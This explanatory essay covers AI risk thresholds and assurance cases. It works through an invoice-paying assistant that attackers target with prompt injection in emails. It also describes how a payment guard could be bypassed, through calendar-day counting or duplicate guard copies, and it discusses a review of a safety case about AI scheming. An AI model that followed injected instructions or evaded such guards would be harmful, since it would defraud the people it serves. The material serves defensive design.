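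METR's findings also show that whether Anthropic passed a strict risk limit would depend on who had the burden of proof. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, so Anthropic would pass if a regulator had to show that the risk was too high. But METR could not be confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so Anthropic would fail if it had to prove that the risk was below the limit.

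### Would numbers help?

Numbers make disagreements easier to see. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had earlier expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. If both had said "moderate acceleration", the disagreement might have gone unnoticed. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

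A precise risk figure can rest on a weak assumption. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, but a setup mistake lets 1% of all dangerous requests bypass it. About 2% then get through, twice the 1% that an analyst unaware of the mistake would calculate.

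A limit also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues, for example, divide a biological attack into five stages, from having the idea to releasing the weapon. If a company makes its estimate for each stage 20% too low, the overall estimate falls by two-thirds, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33, and no single estimate looks unreasonable. They suggest asking a different outside assessor about each stage, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate. This helps against deliberate manipulation, but not against a mistaken view of what AI can do that all the assessors share.

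The case for numeric limits is therefore strongest for harms that leave records, such as ransom attacks, because a regulator can compare last year's estimate with what happened. It is much weaker for extinction, where a limit mainly forces the developer to prove that its system is safe enough. Russell would accept that a developer who cannot prove this may not release its system. A limit of one in 100 million would amount to a ban on any system that could plausibly cause extinction, until someone finds a far better way to show that it won't. Governments could defend such a ban, but they should debate it as one, because no developer can currently show that such a system meets the limit.

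Koessler and colleagues favour a softer rule while risk estimates remain unreliable. A company that exceeded a risk threshold could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but its release would not be blocked automatically. The company would then have less to gain from a low estimate. The regulator would still need to make its own estimate, because companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about who might misuse them.

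## How can the usable methods be combined for one system?

An assurance case can combine a proof, a failure rate and an attack test for one system. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use, and different parts of the argument can use different kinds of evidence. Anyone who has to decide whether to trust the system, such as a regulator or a customer, can see how the evidence supports the conclusion. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced such cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

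### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a small company uses an AI assistant to read the invoices it receives by email and pay them. Anyone can email the company, so an attacker can plant instructions for the assistant. The company therefore lets the assistant only propose payments. A small separate program, the guard, holds the password to the bank account and makes a payment only if it passes three checks:

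- The account is on a list that staff have approved.
- The amount is no more than £500.
- The guard has made fewer than five payments in the past 24 hours.

The company wants to show that this arrangement is safe enough for routine invoices. Its assurance case divides that top claim into four smaller ones:

- Approved accounts: every payment goes to an account on the list.
- Loss cap: the guard pays out no more than £2,500 in any 24 hours.
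- Reliability: server faults delay at most 1% of invoices.
- Attack resistance: on 1 December 2026, two experienced testers who knew the guard's rules finished 40 hours of attacks by email. None of their 1,000 emails made the assistant propose a payment for something the company had not ordered.

An argument explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the top claim, and each smaller claim needs its own evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends making each step of the argument deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. This usually requires a "side claim" that the smaller claims leave nothing out. Here, the side claim is that an email can cause serious harm only through payments or delays. That would be false if the assistant could also reply to emails, because an attacker might get it to reveal customers' details. The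 company would then have to remove that ability or add a claim about it.

### What supports each claim

The company proves the approved-accounts claim and the loss cap from the guard's code. As with CaMeL, the proof assumes that the model may output anything.

The cap gives a limit without any estimate of how likely an attack is:

5 payments × £500 = £2,500.

The company can lose at most this much in 24 hours, however often attackers try, provided the cap holds. If the cap fails, the company could lose everything in the bank account. The company can add a second limit by giving the guard its own account, which never contains more than £5,000 and has no overdraft.

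The cap would be weaker if the guard counted payments by calendar day, because an attacker could get five at 11:59 pm and five more at 12:01 am, taking £5,000 in two minutes. A proof would not reveal this, because the mistake is in the specification. Such mistakes matter in aviation too. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) report that no accident of a modern aircraft was caused by incorrect implementation of the safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to the requirements themselves, as with the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

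The total loss also depends on how quickly staff notice a theft. If they check payments once a week, a thief could take £17,500 before anyone looks. If they check every working morning, a thief could take at most £7,500, between Friday's check and Monday's. Pausing the guard between those two checks would prevent this loss, but the assistant then couldn't make any payments on Fridays or at weekends.

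By the 3/n rule, 300 invoices without a delay are enough to support the 1% reliability claim with 95% confidence. At five payments a day, that would take 60 days. A copy of the system connected to a test version of the bank could process them in an afternoon, but would not reveal faults in the real connection. The 1% figure covers only accidental faults, since an attacker could overload the server at any time by flooding it with email.

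The attack test provides the weakest evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a test measured from the more useful claim people want to draw from it. Here, the test measured what two people achieved in 40 hours, but the company wants to know what other attackers will achieve over the next few months.

The strongest evidence is for the limit on how much the company can lose. The attack test only suggests that losses below that limit will be rare. Without a guard, the attack test would be the main evidence that all the money in the bank account is safe.

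### Weighing the evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that evidence should do more than fit a claim. It should also be less likely if the claim is false. One measure they describe, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

[P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)] / [P(e|c) + P(e|¬c)].

Here P(e|c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, and P(e|¬c) is its probability if c is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim.

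Suppose c is "attackers like our testers cannot get a false invoice paid", and e is that the testers found nothing. If c is true, they were certain to find nothing, so P(e|c) = 1. The score then depends on how often they would miss a real weakness:

- Skilled testers who would miss it 10% of the time give a score of 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82.
- Beginners who would miss it 80% of the time give a score of 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11.
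- Testers who attacked an old model with nothing relevant in common with the current one would give a score of zero, because their result would be equally likely either way.

Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend calculating such scores in most cases, because the probabilities are guesses. They think it is still useful to ask roughly how likely the same result would be if the claim were false.

### Defeaters

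A defeater is a recorded reason why part of the argument might be wrong. Philosophers call a defeater undercutting if it shows that the evidence is inadequate, for example because the testers attacked an earlier version of the assistant. A rebutting defeater directly contradicts a claim, as a bank statement with six payments in one day would contradict the loss cap.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain how to handle them. Suppose a reviewer of the invoice system writes, "There may be more than one guard running."

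1. The loss cap now counts as unsupported, and so does the top claim, until someone investigates.
2. Programmers find that the server starts a second copy of the guard when it is busy. Each copy keeps its own count, so together they could make ten payments. An attacker could cause this by sending thousands of emails at once.
3. The reviewer was right, so the company must change the system. It makes both copies use a single shared count and reserve a place in it before they send a payment.
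4. The company repeats the proof with two copies in the environment model. This refutes the defeater for the new design, but the record stays in the case in case someone later has the same doubt.

The company can also accept a defeater as a residual risk if the possible harm is small enough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why reviewers dismissed a doubt and what they assumed, so that others can reopen it if an assumption stops being true. New doubts will appear after the company starts using the assistant. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a way to rank them so that engineers investigate the most serious first.

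### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it is not. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 leaking fuel reached a hot pipe on one of these aircraft over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the safety case, an assurance case about safety, had declared the aircraft safe, although 40% of the risks it covered, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. It also found that the manufacturers had written the safety case without involving the engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

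Haddon-Cave concluded that military safety cases tended to be self-fulfilling because people wrote them to argue that a system was safe instead of to find out how it might be unsafe. He still considers them invaluable when used properly. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, is more critical of them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the problems she identifies, including confirmation bias, are similar to those Haddon-Cave found. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 mailing-list post, Leveson argues that a required process avoids this bias because developers do not choose what to show the regulator.

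A required process works best when regulators already know what to look for. It is less reliable against attackers, who look for whatever the process leaves out. The company could require certain checks every time, such as testing whether the assistant can bypass the guard, and also ask reviewers to look for other problems.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that confirmation bias and complacency are the main dangers in assurance, and Assurance 2.0 tries to counter them by searching for defeaters. The search helps only if reviewers look for serious defeaters, because developers could fill a case with doubts that are easy to dismiss. Another of their remedies is a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. A counter-case for the invoice system might begin, "A thief will trick our staff into approving the wrong account."

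Outside reviewers can find problems that developers miss. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people spent about four person-months examining a published safety case for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, partly because doing so would require the stealth of the most skilled humans. The reviewers found that the case did not define "severe harm" or say which parts of Google would use the model. They also gave examples of people causing great damage without stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

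Knight Capital's loss shows that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and cause enormous losses before anyone can stop it, which weakens the argument that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. The loss was an accident, so it does not show that a deliberate saboteur would escape notice. The reviewers needed little help from DeepMind to find this, but they could find it only because DeepMind had published its argument.

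The review is good evidence that criticism improves an assurance case, but not that assurance cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call confirmation bias a credible objection to safety cases, although they reject some other objections. Bloomfield (2026) warns in *Understanding* that AI tools could make the problem worse by producing long, tidy cases that nobody understands. He suggests that each person involved write down what they understand about the system so that others can challenge it. In the invoice example, the staff who process invoices should take part, because they know how often suppliers change their bank details.

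### When an assumption stops being true

An assurance case can be correct when the company writes it and wrong a month later. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends that cases for AI agents keep track of changes to their assumptions and of events that would invalidate them. For each claim in the invoice example, the company plans what to look for and what to do:

| Claim | Assumptions | What would refute it | How staff would notice | What happens then |
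|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved accounts | Only the guard can reach the bank, and only staff can change the list | A payment to an account that staff never approved | They compare payments with a separate copy of the list every working day | They revoke the guard's access to the bank, then restore the guard and the list from clean copies |
| Loss cap | The guard's clock is right, and the bank carries out each payment only once | A sixth payment within 24 hours, or one above £500 | The bank sends them an alert for every payment | They revoke access and correct the fault before reconnecting the guard |
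| Reliability | Faults are like those in the test, and nobody is causing them | Four delays among 100 invoices, which has only a 2% chance if the true rate is 1% | A log records when each invoice arrives and when the guard pays it | They pay invoices themselves, repair the server and repeat the test |
| Attack resistance | The assistant has not changed, and attackers are no better than the testers | A proposed payment for something the company did not order | They compare proposed payments with orders, and try newly published attacks | They stop using the assistant until a new attack test |

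The attack-resistance claim also needs an expiry date. The company might choose 1 March 2027, or sooner if it changes the model or someone publishes a new kind of prompt injection. The three months are a judgement, since there are no data on how long such a result lasts. DeepMind's reviewers recommend justifying how long a case remains valid and explaining what behaviour would invalidate it. They think this matters especially for AI, because the case is convincing only while the model lacks certain abilities, and developers are working to add many of them.

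Companies also need to check assumptions that seem obvious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that had internet access when Anthropic believed they did not. The invoice company assumes that only the guard can reach the bank, so a test program on the assistant's server could try to contact the bank directly every night. If it gets through, staff can revoke access before an attacker finds the same route. If it fails, they know only that the routes it tried are closed.

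### Switching to a simpler system

The monitor and backup for the chemical tank described earlier are an example of runtime assurance, which lets engineers use a complex controller they cannot fully check. The backup is a simpler controller they can check thoroughly. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a monitor or guard where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a reactor's protection system can check a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without a detailed model of the core. In 2025 they found that none of the company or national AI safety frameworks they examined mentioned such designs. Those frameworks relied on weaker evidence, such as red-teaming, and on adjusting the model itself.

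In the invoice example, the guard can check a payment without understanding the invoice. The simpler controller is an ordinary program, with no AI, that queues every invoice for staff. It can also make regular payments that staff set up in advance, such as rent, within the guard's usual limits.

The guard blocks any payment that breaks a rule, but it also needs a rule for when to stop accepting proposals from the assistant. A proposed payment to an unapproved account may mean that an attacker has fooled the assistant, or just that a supplier has changed banks. The company might therefore switch to the simpler program after three such proposals in a day. An attacker could then force the switch by sending three emails, so the company must be able to work without the assistant for a few days. Staff should switch the assistant back on themselves after they find the cause, because if it returned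 automatically each morning, the attacker could try again every day.

An invoice system can safely respond by stopping because most invoices can wait. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its backup must be able to fly and land it, which makes the backup harder to build and check.

If a payment breaks one of the guard's rules, the attacker may already control the server, so staff should phone the bank to revoke the guard's access rather than send a command through the server. They also need to change the passwords and ask the bank to recover the money. Before reconnecting the guard, they should record the incident as a defeater and find out which assumption failed. Otherwise they might restore a clean copy with the same weakness.

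### What the protection costs

Each measure limits what the assistant can do. Suppose the company receives 60 invoices a month. Nine are for more than £500, three others come from new suppliers, and another three arrive after the guard has made five payments that day. Staff have to handle the large invoices and those from new suppliers, which make up 12 of the 60, or 20%. The three that arrive after the fifth payment wait until the next day, and the assistant pays the other 45 on time.

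Raising the limit to £1,000 might let the assistant pay five of the nine large invoices, but it would double the possible daily loss to £5,000. If staff take five minutes to pay each invoice, the lower limit adds only 25 minutes of work a month. A company with thousands of large invoices might reasonably choose a higher limit.

The other measures have costs too:

- To add a supplier, staff must phone a number they already trust, so a new supplier may wait longer for its first payment.
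- A separate bank account needs regular top-ups, and payments stop when it is empty.
- Changing the guard, for example to pay in another currency, means repeating the proof.
- The company has to keep using an older model until testers have attacked the new one.
- Each false alarm sends every invoice to staff until they have found the cause.

Some of these drawbacks make the protection less likely to last. If staff often have to split £900 invoices into two payments to get them past the guard, they will probably ask for a higher limit. The company should then reassess the loss cap instead of treating the new limit as a minor settings change.

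### What remains unprotected

None of these measures prevents fraud through an approved account. A dishonest supplier could send false invoices, or a thief could take over a supplier's bank account. The guard would still pay invoices of £500 or less until it reached its daily limit. Comparing payments with orders would reveal an invoice for something the company never ordered, but staff would also need to check deliveries to catch an invoice for goods that were ordered but never arrived.

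An attacker might also target the staff who maintain the list, commonly by posing as a supplier and emailing new bank details. If an employee approves the new account without phoning the supplier, the guard will send money to the thief, and the approved-accounts claim will still be true. A dishonest employee could also approve a fraudulent account deliberately. Requiring two people to approve each new account would make both frauds harder but would slow every genuine change.

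Small overcharges are the hardest to notice. A supplier who adds £20 to each of 40 invoices gains £800 without breaking any of the guard's rules. The guard could compare each invoice with the agreed price, but staff would have to enter those prices themselves, because an attacker could change any price the assistant read from an email.
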